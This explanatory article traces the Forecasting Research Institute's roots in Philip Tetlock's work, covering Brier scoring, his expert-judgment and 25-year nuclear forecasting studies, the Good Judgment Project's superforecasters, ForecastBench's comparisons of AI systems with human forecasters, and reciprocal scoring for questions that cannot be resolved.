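# How the Forecasting Research Institute grew out of Philip Tetlock's forecasting research

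## Tetlock's study of expert political judgment

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), announced in December 2022, is a research organisation that asks experts and people with strong forecasting records to estimate probabilities on topics such as AI progress, biological weapons and nuclear risk. *About FRI* describes its work as building on that of its chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Nobody can yet check FRI's estimates of catastrophe from AI against what happens, so much of the case for taking them seriously rests on earlier studies, in which Tetlock asked about nearer events and compared the forecasts with the outcomes.

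### How a forecast gets a score

A probability forecast attaches a number to a claim precise enough to settle later. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that a named country will test a nuclear weapon by a given date. Forecasters use "resolution" to mean checking what happened against criteria fixed in advance. Most public commentary is too vague to resolve. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, reported that people who hear "could" or "might" in isolation take the words to mean anything from about 10% to about 85%, so predictions that rely on them can't be scored.

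The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who said 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, her expected score, where lower is better, is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she claims certainty, it is 0.30, and no other report beats 0.21. A formula under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting their true belief is called a proper scoring rule. The unsquared gap isn't one, because the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for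 reporting 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur, so that things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster can achieve this without much insight by using the base rate, which is how often such events have happened in comparable cases. If 12% of the countries on a list acquire nuclear weapons, someone who gives every country a 12% chance has perfect calibration and a Brier score of about 0.1, but hasn't shown which countries are more likely to acquire them. Doing that takes a separate skill, called discrimination. A low Brier score on rare events therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple rule on the same questions.

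### Nearly twenty years of predictions

Tetlock came to the subject in 1984, newly tenured at Berkeley, during a bitter argument over the future of the Soviet Union. As he recalled in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, liberals feared that the Reagan administration was driving the Soviet leadership into retrenchment and perhaps towards nuclear war, while conservatives thought the Soviet system could be contained but would not change. Then Mikhail Gorbachev took power and began reforms that neither camp had expected. Afterwards, both camps claimed that events had proved them right. Conservatives said American pressure had worked, and liberals said the Soviet economy was crumbling anyway.

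Tetlock responded by collecting predictions beforehand, first from specialists on the Soviet Union. He ran small forecasting tournaments, contests in which many people give probabilities for the same questions and are scored for accuracy. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped him get funding from the MacArthur Foundation. Over lunch, Kahneman guessed that the average expert would struggle to beat an attentive reader of the *New York Times*.

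The project grew into the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that most had doctorates and that the group averaged 12 years in their field. A typical question gave three possible outcomes, such as a governing party losing, keeping or strengthening its majority, and the expert assigned a probability to each. Each expert answered questions about four countries, two inside their speciality and two outside it, on about seventeen variables such as growth, defence spending and changes of leader.

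Published counts of the forecasts appear to conflict. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) gives about 29,000 predictions, while *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) gives 82,361 forecasts. The larger figure probably counts three probabilities for each three-option question, since a third of 82,361 is about 27,500.

The average expert only just beat the "dart-throwing chimp", a rule that gives every option equal odds. The average expert did slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same, as Dan Gardner and Tetlock wrote in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Formal statistical models outperformed all the experts. Experts were also overconfident. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events they gave a 90% chance happened about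 70% of the time.

Specialist knowledge helped very little. On questions three to five years out, experts' probabilities differed from the true frequencies by about 16 percentage points in their own field and about 14 outside it. The two groups were equally good at discrimination, meaning telling what would happen from what would not. These figures are calculated from scores that Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reproduces from the book. On questions a year or two out, specialists were slightly better at discrimination.

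Tetlock also tested Berkeley psychology undergraduates, who did far worse than the experts and worse than if they had assigned equal odds to every outcome. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2007), thought Tetlock had made too little of this. He argued that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessers, because Tetlock left out "dumb questions" that experts would have answered well and grouped the possible answers into sensible ranges, so that a random guess could never be absurd. Caplan has a point about how much better experts are than the public, but his argument doesn't change the fact that experts lost to predictions of "more of the same", which is the comparison a user of forecasts should care about.

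### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock found that style of thinking explained why some experts did better than others, while ideology, qualifications and access to classified information did not. He called the two styles "hedgehog" and "fox", labels he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin had taken them from the Greek poet Archilochus, who wrote that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explained most events through a single idea, such as faith in free markets or the expectation of environmental collapse, and did so with great confidence. Foxes borrowed from many sources, qualified their claims and said "however" more often than "moreover".

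Gardner and Tetlock reported that hedgehogs did worse than random guessing would have, while foxes beat it and sometimes beat simple extrapolation, though never by much. Tschoegl and Armstrong were harsher, concluding that neither group beat simple rules. Foxes also learned more when outcomes went against them. They moved their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribed, while hedgehogs moved theirs by 19%.

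Collins describes two complications. First, the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because extreme errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The finding is therefore much more useful for choosing which individual to trust than for deciding whose forecasts to leave out of an average. Second, foxes did badly when a question was divided into many detailed scenarios. When Tetlock asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada in this way, the foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09 on average, when they should have added up to 1. The foxes had imagined many routes to an outcome and found each one plausible. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards didn't fix the problem, and the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

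### What the study did not show

The book's comparison of experts to chimps is better remembered than the rest of it. Michael Gove, the British politician who said during the Brexit campaign that the country had had enough of experts, cited Tetlock's findings in support. Tetlock called this a "somewhat dangerous misreading" in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*. A milder version still circulates. Harford (2026) wrote in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the specialists were barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps.

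In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) correct the claim that Tetlock's study of expert political judgment showed experts were no better than chimps. The study found that experts struggled to beat colleagues from other fields, and to beat base rates when predicting changes in leadership, policy and the economy. It is fair to say that experts were barely better than chimps on average, and Tetlock has said so himself in much the same words.

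Their other correction is that the study could not show that forecasting beyond five years is futile, because its main data stopped at about that point. Accuracy did fall as events grew more distant, but only modestly. By the book's own measure, specialists' forecasts accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes on short questions and 13% on longer ones. Tetlock bears some blame for the confusion, because he wrote in a 2015 book with Gardner, which Open Philanthropy quotes, that experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out".

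### The forecasts that came due in 2022

Tetlock had also asked longer-range questions of 13 forecasters in 1988 and another 34 in 1997, and the last of the 25-year forecasts could be checked in 2022. Each group estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them states, was to declare itself a nuclear power and conduct a verifiable test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Forecasters counted as experts if their career or writing had centred on the topic. There were four experts in 1988, and in 1997 there were eleven on proliferation and nine on borders. The others were well-educated generalists.

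The table gives average Brier scores. The "base-rate rule" assigns every case a probability equal to how often the outcome later occurred. No one could have known that frequency at the time, so the rule is harder to beat than it looks.

| Topic and horizon | Cases that changed | Base-rate rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
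| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Proliferation, all | 8% | 0.07 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Borders, all | 15% | 0.13 | 0.092 | 0.097 |

On proliferation, the experts clearly outperformed the non-experts, scoring 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). At 25 years, the experts had given an average probability of 72% to the cases that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not, while the non-experts had given 52% and 13%. The experts also had a lower rate of false alarms. When they put a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

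Experts had no clear advantage over non-experts on borders and secession. They scored 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a difference that chance easily explains. Error grew about two and a half times as fast with each added year as it did on proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed for a bomb follows well-understood principles, while political science has no equally firm principles to explain why borders move.

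The evidence for the proliferation result is limited because only three countries changed status: India and Pakistan, which tested in 1998, and North Korea, which tested in 2006. The significance test treats 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate observations, but the same countries recur across horizons and across the two surveys, so the combinations provide less independent evidence than 126 separate observations would.

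Tetlock and colleagues are blunt about other defects. They chose slow-moving variables to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and say that whatever predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The probability scale ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the instructions told anyone closer to 0 than to 0.1 to round down. This discards most of the information that matters for studying rare catastrophes, because forecasters had to answer zero whether they thought an event had a 4% chance or a one-in-a-million chance. Zeros made up 65% of all answers.

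### Adding up small risks

The forecasters also had to reason about risk that accumulates. If an event has probability f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one occurrence in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. Tetlock and colleagues use a 1% annual risk of nuclear war purely as an illustration. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, so the chance of at least one is 63.4%. It is a mistake to add the annual risks, which gives 100%, or to average them, which gives 1%.

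People's answers were closer to the compounding formula than to simple addition, but most who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little as the horizon lengthened. Under the formula, a 20% probability over five years becomes 36% over ten and 67% over twenty-five. The proliferation experts came closest to the formula. It assumes a constant risk, so departing from it isn't a mistake when the risk rises or falls over time.

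In 1997 Tetlock also asked about the use of nuclear weapons in combat. Proliferation experts put the probability at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others put it at 13% and 18%. No such use occurred, so the experts scored better. If it had occurred before 2007, they would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. The experts thus did better partly because they gave lower probabilities for something that did not happen, and history cannot be rerun to see how likely that outcome was. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been about a 28% chance of 25 years without nuclear use. The two groups gave nearly identical forecasts for 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%), so knowing which group had the better record does not help anyone choose between those forecasts.

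### Is long-range forecasting possible?

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded Tetlock's research, searched for past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead but learned little from their track record. Many were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few included probabilities, and even fewer had a baseline for comparison.

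That is compatible with what Tetlock calls radical scepticism, the view that long-range political forecasting is hopeless in principle. One argument for this view draws on chaos theory. *Why prediction is pointless* (Collins, 2016) excerpts an example from Tetlock's book, originally from the economist Deirdre McCloskey, in which next year's deer population depends on this year's through the equation xₜ₊₁ = βxₜ(1 − xₜ). When β is 3.94 in one simulation and 3.935 in another, the two populations stay almost identical for several years but have clearly diverged by year 25. If societies behave like that, no one can measure the present well enough to forecast far ahead.

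*The Probability Conflation*, a reply to a 2022 article by Tetlock and coauthors, raises a different objection. It argues that expert judgment fails to reflect tail risk (the danger from rare, very large events) and that forecasting tournaments don't fit the statistical methods designed for such risk. For example, a yes-or-no question about war has the same answer whether the war kills thousands of people or billions.

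Tetlock and colleagues partly concede this point. For cataclysms, they would replace the Brier score with a logarithmic one, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If a catastrophe occurs, forecasters who had said 1% and 0.1% get nearly the same Brier score, 0.98 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9.

Tetlock's own position, which he calls moderate meliorism, is that predictability comes in pockets. Some systems correct themselves after a shock, and some subjects rest on sounder science than others, so how fast accuracy declines has to be measured topic by topic. The 25-year data fit this view fairly well, since they show predictability in one area but not in another. But they would fit almost any moderate view, and Tetlock and colleagues admit that both camps can explain away nearly any result.

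As a remedy, they propose that the camps design studies together and bet on the outcome beforehand. A sceptic might expect the experts' advantage beyond five years to be zero, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, and a meliorist might expect 0.20, give or take 0.15. The advantage on proliferation was 0.40. If it appeared again on questions that both sides had picked, the meliorist would be mildly surprised, and the sceptic would find it very hard to explain.

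## The Good Judgment Project and the superforecasters

Tetlock's study of expert political judgment measured how accurate experts were, and his next large project tested ways to make forecasts more accurate. This was the Good Judgment Project, which he led from 2011 to 2015 with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and Don Moore of Berkeley's business school. Its research team competed in a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies. The project called roughly the top 2% of its participants "superforecasters", and FRI now uses superforecasters in its own studies.

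### Why an intelligence agency paid for a tournament

Intelligence and military analysts usually express uncertainty in words, which readers can misunderstand. As Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

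In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences report called for systematic tracking of the accuracy of analysts' forecasts. According to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, responded with the tournament. IARPA called the programme Aggregative Contingent Estimation because it aimed to find better ways to collect and combine many people's probability estimates. Five university-based teams competed. Each recruited its own forecasters and ran its own website, but all five answered the same questions, and the team with the lowest Brier score won.

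The Good Judgment team entered the forecasting tournament because experts had done poorly in Tetlock's earlier study and it wanted to know whether training, collaboration and the wisdom of crowds could do better, as it explained in Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*. It recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests. Most were American men, and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training, so they were not representative of the public. The project paid them $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of their accuracy.

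IARPA chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012, and whether the credit-rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt within a period of about two months. The 199 questions of the first two years stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 102. Forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed. By the end of the programme the project had collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions.

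### Training and teamwork

The project randomly assigned people to different working conditions, so differences in accuracy between the groups can be attributed to the conditions. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report the results in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. Some forecasters got no training. Others took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to start from base rates, average the estimates of polls, models and experts, and guard against overconfidence. A third group took a course that taught them to imagine more scenarios and warned them against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1, the mistake Tetlock's foxes had made about Canada.

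The project also varied how much contact forecasters had with each other. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some joined teams of up to 25 who shared news and criticised each other's reasoning online. Teams can pool information, but they can also fall into groupthink, and people who work alone make more independent errors, which tend to cancel out when their forecasts are averaged.

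In the first year, forecasters given probability training did better than those given scenario training, who did better than those given none. Teams did better than people who could see the crowd's forecasts, who did better than people working alone. The project repeated the most successful conditions in the second year. The table gives average Brier scores for individual forecasters that year, on questions that were open for at least a month. Its figures are half those in the project's papers, which sum the squared errors for all possible answers and so double the score on a yes-or-no question.

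| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Teamwork helped more than training. Mellers and colleagues (2015) reported correlations with accuracy of 0.30 for being in a team and 0.17 for being trained, which correspond to about 9% and 3% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. Both effects were modest, but the training took only 45 minutes and its benefit lasted for a forecasting season of eight months or more.

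Personal traits mattered about as much. Intelligence and political knowledge each had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy, and scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking had a correlation of 0.10. The project also asked forecasters whether they were more like a hedgehog or a fox, and their answers did not significantly predict accuracy. This is only weak evidence against Tetlock's earlier finding, because a single question about oneself is a crude measure, but it gives no support to choosing forecasters by asking them how they think.

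### How the project chose superforecasters

After the first year, the project took the five best performers from each of its twelve experimental groups and put these 60 people into five elite teams. The teams then beat every other group by a wide margin. Their forecasts in the first week of a question were about as accurate as those made in the last week by untrained people working alone, when much more was known.

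If luck had put the superforecasters at the top, their scores should have drifted back towards the average in the second year. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this "regression to the mean". A later paper, *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015), reports that they showed no such regression two years in a row.

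This doesn't prove that the superforecasters' skill was there from the start. The project moved all 60 into elite teams at once, so it had no equally good forecasters in ordinary conditions to compare them with. The new teams may have raised their accuracy enough to hide some regression to the mean. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Mellers and colleagues conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

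Better evidence of lasting skill comes from forecasters who never joined the elite teams. The 2015 study of individual differences ranked people after the first 25 questions had closed, when they had attempted about 15 each. On the remaining questions, the top 100 were more accurate than the bottom 100 by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. Some of that gap probably reflects training and teamwork, because many people stayed in the same experimental condition throughout. Still, a short record on questions of this kind predicts later accuracy on similar ones.

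### Combining the forecasts

For each question in the tournament, the project submitted a single probability calculated from many people's forecasts. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the project's most successful formula, which gave less weight to old forecasts and more weight to people who had better records or put in more effort, and then usually pushed the result towards 0 or 1. This last step, called extremising, works on the odds, p/(1 − p), which are 4 for a probability of 80%.

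Suppose three people forecast 60%, 70% and 80%. Their odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4. The third has the best record and gets a weight of one half, while the others get a quarter each. The weighted geometric mean of the odds is

1.5^0.25 × 2.33^0.25 × 4^0.5 ≈ 2.74,

which is a probability of 73%. Extremising raises these odds to a power. With an exponent of 2, picked here for illustration, they become about 7.5, and the forecast becomes 88%. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.07 to 0.01. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.54 to 0.78.

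The combined forecast can reasonably be more confident than any of the three because each person may know something the others don't. If three people reach about 70% from separate pieces of evidence, someone who had all the evidence would often be surer than any of them. If they have all read the same newspaper article, there is no reason to be surer, and the right exponent is closer to 1. The project therefore estimated the exponent from questions that had already resolved. The full method beat a simple average of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60%.

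That dependence on resolved questions makes the formula very hard to use for rare catastrophes. An exponent of 2 would turn a 3% forecast into one of about 0.1%, and without outcomes to learn from, nobody can tell whether that makes the forecast more or less accurate.

### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues also used the project's data to test the common view that exact probabilities about world politics are false precision. They took 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions, rounded each one to the midpoint of the range that a verbal category would cover, and scored them again. If the fine detail had been noise, rounding would not have made the scores worse.

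Rounding forecasts into categories made them less accurate, by an amount that depended on the scale. The average Brier score got 31% worse with two categories, equivalent to "likely" and "unlikely", and 12% worse with three. It got only 0.7% worse with the seven phrases that US intelligence agencies adopted in 2015, so the case against that scale is weak for most forecasters.

Superforecasters lost far more accuracy: on the median question, rounding to three categories made their scores 55% worse, and rounding to two made them 142% worse. These percentages are large partly because superforecasters' errors were very small to begin with. A 2% forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004, and rounding the forecast up to 7% raises the score to about 0.005. Superforecasters lost the most on forecasts near 0% and 100%, where rounding had also removed detail from Tetlock's 25-year forecasts.

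### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

The project's most famous result is that superforecasters beat professional analysts with access to secret information by 30%. The claim comes from a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius on 1 November 2013. He cited an unnamed participant and wrote that the top forecasters had outperformed the average analyst with access to intercepted communications by about 30%.

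The study people usually cite for the claim came later. In it, IARPA's programme manager, Seth Goldstein, and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market where analysts traded on whether events would happen and the price served as a probability. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, and the two say they don't know what he had seen.

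The winning method pooled the answers of thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters, then weighted them and moved them closer to 0% or 100%. Members of the project have nonetheless credited the result to superforecasters, as in their 2017 paper *How generalizable is good judgment*. Good Judgment now says it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

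Much of the lead may also have come from the way the project combined its forecasts mathematically. The research consultancy Arb points out in its review of the evidence, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), that the project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts when both groups used prediction markets. A plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Goldstein's team also chose the best of many methods after seeing the results, though several others came within 2% of it.

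It is also unclear how well the market represented expert analysis. A commenter on Arb's review noted that intelligence analysts specialise, while the questions ranged widely, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on a question about the price of the rouble. It is not settled whether the market was more accurate than the agencies' ordinary written reports. One study found that it was, but relied on five analysts to guess what probabilities the reports implied, and Mandel (2019) replied in *Too soon to tell* that the study did not settle the matter.

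The comparison does support the claim that the forecasts of a crowd of volunteers without security clearances, combined well, can beat an internal market of professionals, which is still impressive. It doesn't show that superforecasters know better than specialists. Arb found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It was unpublished, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%.

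### Questions that resolved soon

The forecasts in the data that Friedman and colleagues used were made an average of 76 days before their questions closed, and they say no conclusions can be drawn from it about forecasts made several years ahead. The project's methods also relied on conditions that are rare in long-range forecasting. Participants got a new score whenever a question closed, so they could learn from their mistakes, and they could usually find similar past events to start from.

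For example, one first-year question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea between September and December 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without such a death. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams scored 0.72 on it, worse than the 0.66 scored by untrained people working alone. Their method was still sensible, and it led to better scores over 199 questions. A forecaster estimating the chance of human extinction has no such base rate and no large set of similar questions on which to show that the method works.

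### ForecastBench

FRI has applied the tournament method most directly in ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems forecast. Tetlock coauthored the paper on its design, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have learned the answers in training. The benchmark releases 1,000 questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software writes the rest from regularly updated data, such as the number of protests in Niger each month.

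For the human baseline, FRI draws 200 questions from the same set, surveys members of the public and superforecasters, and takes each group's median forecast on each question. Survey participants get the questions about ten days before forecasts are due, while AI developers get them only 24 hours before the same deadline. Half the questions for AI systems are about combinations of two events. FRI leaves these out of the human set because superforecasters' time is expensive.

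Questions based on a data series require forecasts at eight horizons, from a week to ten years, while market questions require one probability. Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores forecasts by their distance from the previous day's crowd forecast on the site where the question originated, so an AI system scores well by agreeing with that crowd.

In 2024 the best large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, did about as well as the public's median forecast and significantly worse than the superforecasters' median forecast. In July 2025 Lu reported in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* that, on 464 questions, leading models had better Brier scores than the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus but much worse scores than a group of expert forecasters.

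In July 2026, FRI announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, meaning that the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, as de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. The superforecasters' median was still at the top of FRI's published scores. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, but he has since changed his mind. In August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in Metaculus's Summer Cup, which was still under way. However, de Neufville likens such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests.

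The evidence for parity so far covers only shorter horizons. ForecastBench collected its first forecasts in 2024, so none of its three-, five- or ten-year forecasts had come due by July 2026.

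## Scoring questions that cannot be resolved

The Good Judgment Project could rank its forecasters and tune its formulas because its questions resolved within months. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) set out how a forecasting tournament might work for questions about threats to humanity over the coming decades. Much of FRI's early research followed that plan.

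### Rigour and relevance

Researchers can score short-run questions rigorously, but the answers may have little to do with the risks that matter most. For example, researchers will know by 2030 whether an AI system has passed a certain programming test. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070 matters far more, but the answer will come too late to help anyone prevent it.

Some important questions can never be resolved. If a government makes people wear masks in a pandemic, nobody can observe how many would have died that year without the rule. Other questions have no outcome to check even in principle, such as which forecasting question is most worth asking or which explanation is most insightful.

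Comparing forecasts with and without a policy can also give a misleading estimate of the policy's effect. Suppose researchers ask how many people will die if the government mandates masks, and how many will die if it doesn't. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when a pandemic is severe, so a forecaster who thinks masks save lives could still sensibly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, avoid this problem by asking forecasters to imagine that the policy takes effect immediately and nothing else changes. This isolates the policy's effect, but the question can never resolve because the imagined change doesn't happen.

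### How reciprocal scoring works

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and randomly divide them into two teams that cannot communicate with each other. Everyone answers the same question, knowing that their prize depends on how close they come to the other team's median forecast. The organisers can score the forecasts as soon as both teams have finished, even if the question is about the year 2100. Karger and his coauthors call this kind of score an intersubjective metric because it measures how well forecasters predict each other's judgments.

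The idea behind reciprocal scoring goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers find prettiest. Competitors have no reason to pick the faces they like best themselves, so it isn't obvious why reciprocal scoring should produce honest forecasts.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If all three say 500 million, none of them gains by changing their answer. But the same is true if all three say 0, so they can win the same prize with no effort.

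Three assumptions rule out the lazy outcomes. First, Anna always does the careful work, and the prize is large enough to make it worthwhile for her. Second, Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster will do the work, but not necessarily which one. Third, everyone believes that careful work would lead them all to the same answer. Bob and Charlie then can't win with 0 or 100 million, so their best strategy is to do the work too.

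These assumptions are demanding, and the researchers suggest ways to make them more realistic. If the teams are made up of superforecasters, each has reason to expect serious work from the other. Anonymity makes it harder for friends on opposite teams to agree on an answer. Large teams reduce the temptation to ignore evidence that the other side may have missed. If each person has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). A team of 12, about the size the researchers used in practice, will miss it 28% of the time.

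### A test against real outcomes

In June 2021, the researchers tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions that would resolve at the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in New York. Open Philanthropy and IARPA, the intelligence research agency that sponsored the Good Judgment Project's tournament, helped pay for the work.

The main sample was 1,284 people recruited online. For each question, they gave the five numbers that they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for five $100 prizes for accuracy and was told that Brier scoring would decide the winners. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, a lottery decided who won. Seventeen superforecasters also answered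 the questions.

The table shows the median forecaster's error in each group. The errors are squared distances from the outcome, rescaled so that the control group's average is zero, and lower is better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts pull up its average.

| Group | People | Error of the 50% forecast | Error of all five forecasts | Median minutes spent |
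|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, the error of the 50% forecast, reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. Brier scoring did slightly better on a second measure, which adds up the distances of all five forecasts from the outcome (p = 0.03). That difference is hard to interpret because the second measure favours people who give narrow ranges, even without good reason to be confident, and the instructions for the Brier group included an example in which a narrower range won.

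The study shows that people will work about as hard to predict what good forecasters will say as to predict what will happen, at least over a few weeks. It is a weaker test of the full method, in which two teams predict each other. Here the panel of superforecasters was trying to predict real events, so the participants' target was tied to the facts. The participants also don't seem to have known much about what the panel would say. The reciprocal group's median forecast for new cases in India was about 122,000, close to the Brier group's 118,000 and far from the superforecasters' 75,000. Most participants probably treated "what will happen?" and "what will the superforecasters say?" as the same question, which is what the designers wanted.

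### Ranking COVID-19 policies

The second study used reciprocal scoring on questions that could never be resolved. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They then estimated the toll under each of 13 policies, assuming that the whole country adopted the policy at once. Two of the policies combined several measures. Over two weeks, the forecasters worked alone for four days and with their teams for the rest. They earned bonuses for coming close to the other team's median.

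The table gives the forecasters' median estimates for 2020.

| Policy | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| Mask mandate, stay-at-home order and free masks | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 |
| School closures, vaccine prize and contact tracing | 20,000 |
| Making and distributing free masks | 16,500 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 |
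| $100 billion for testing | 13,500 |
| Closing indoor dining | 10,250 |
| Closing universities | 10,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 |

The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They also allowed sensibly for overlap between the policies' effects. Their separate estimates for the three measures in the top bundle add up to about 65,000 deaths prevented, but they expected the bundle to prevent only 48,000, presumably because masks do less good when people are already staying at home.

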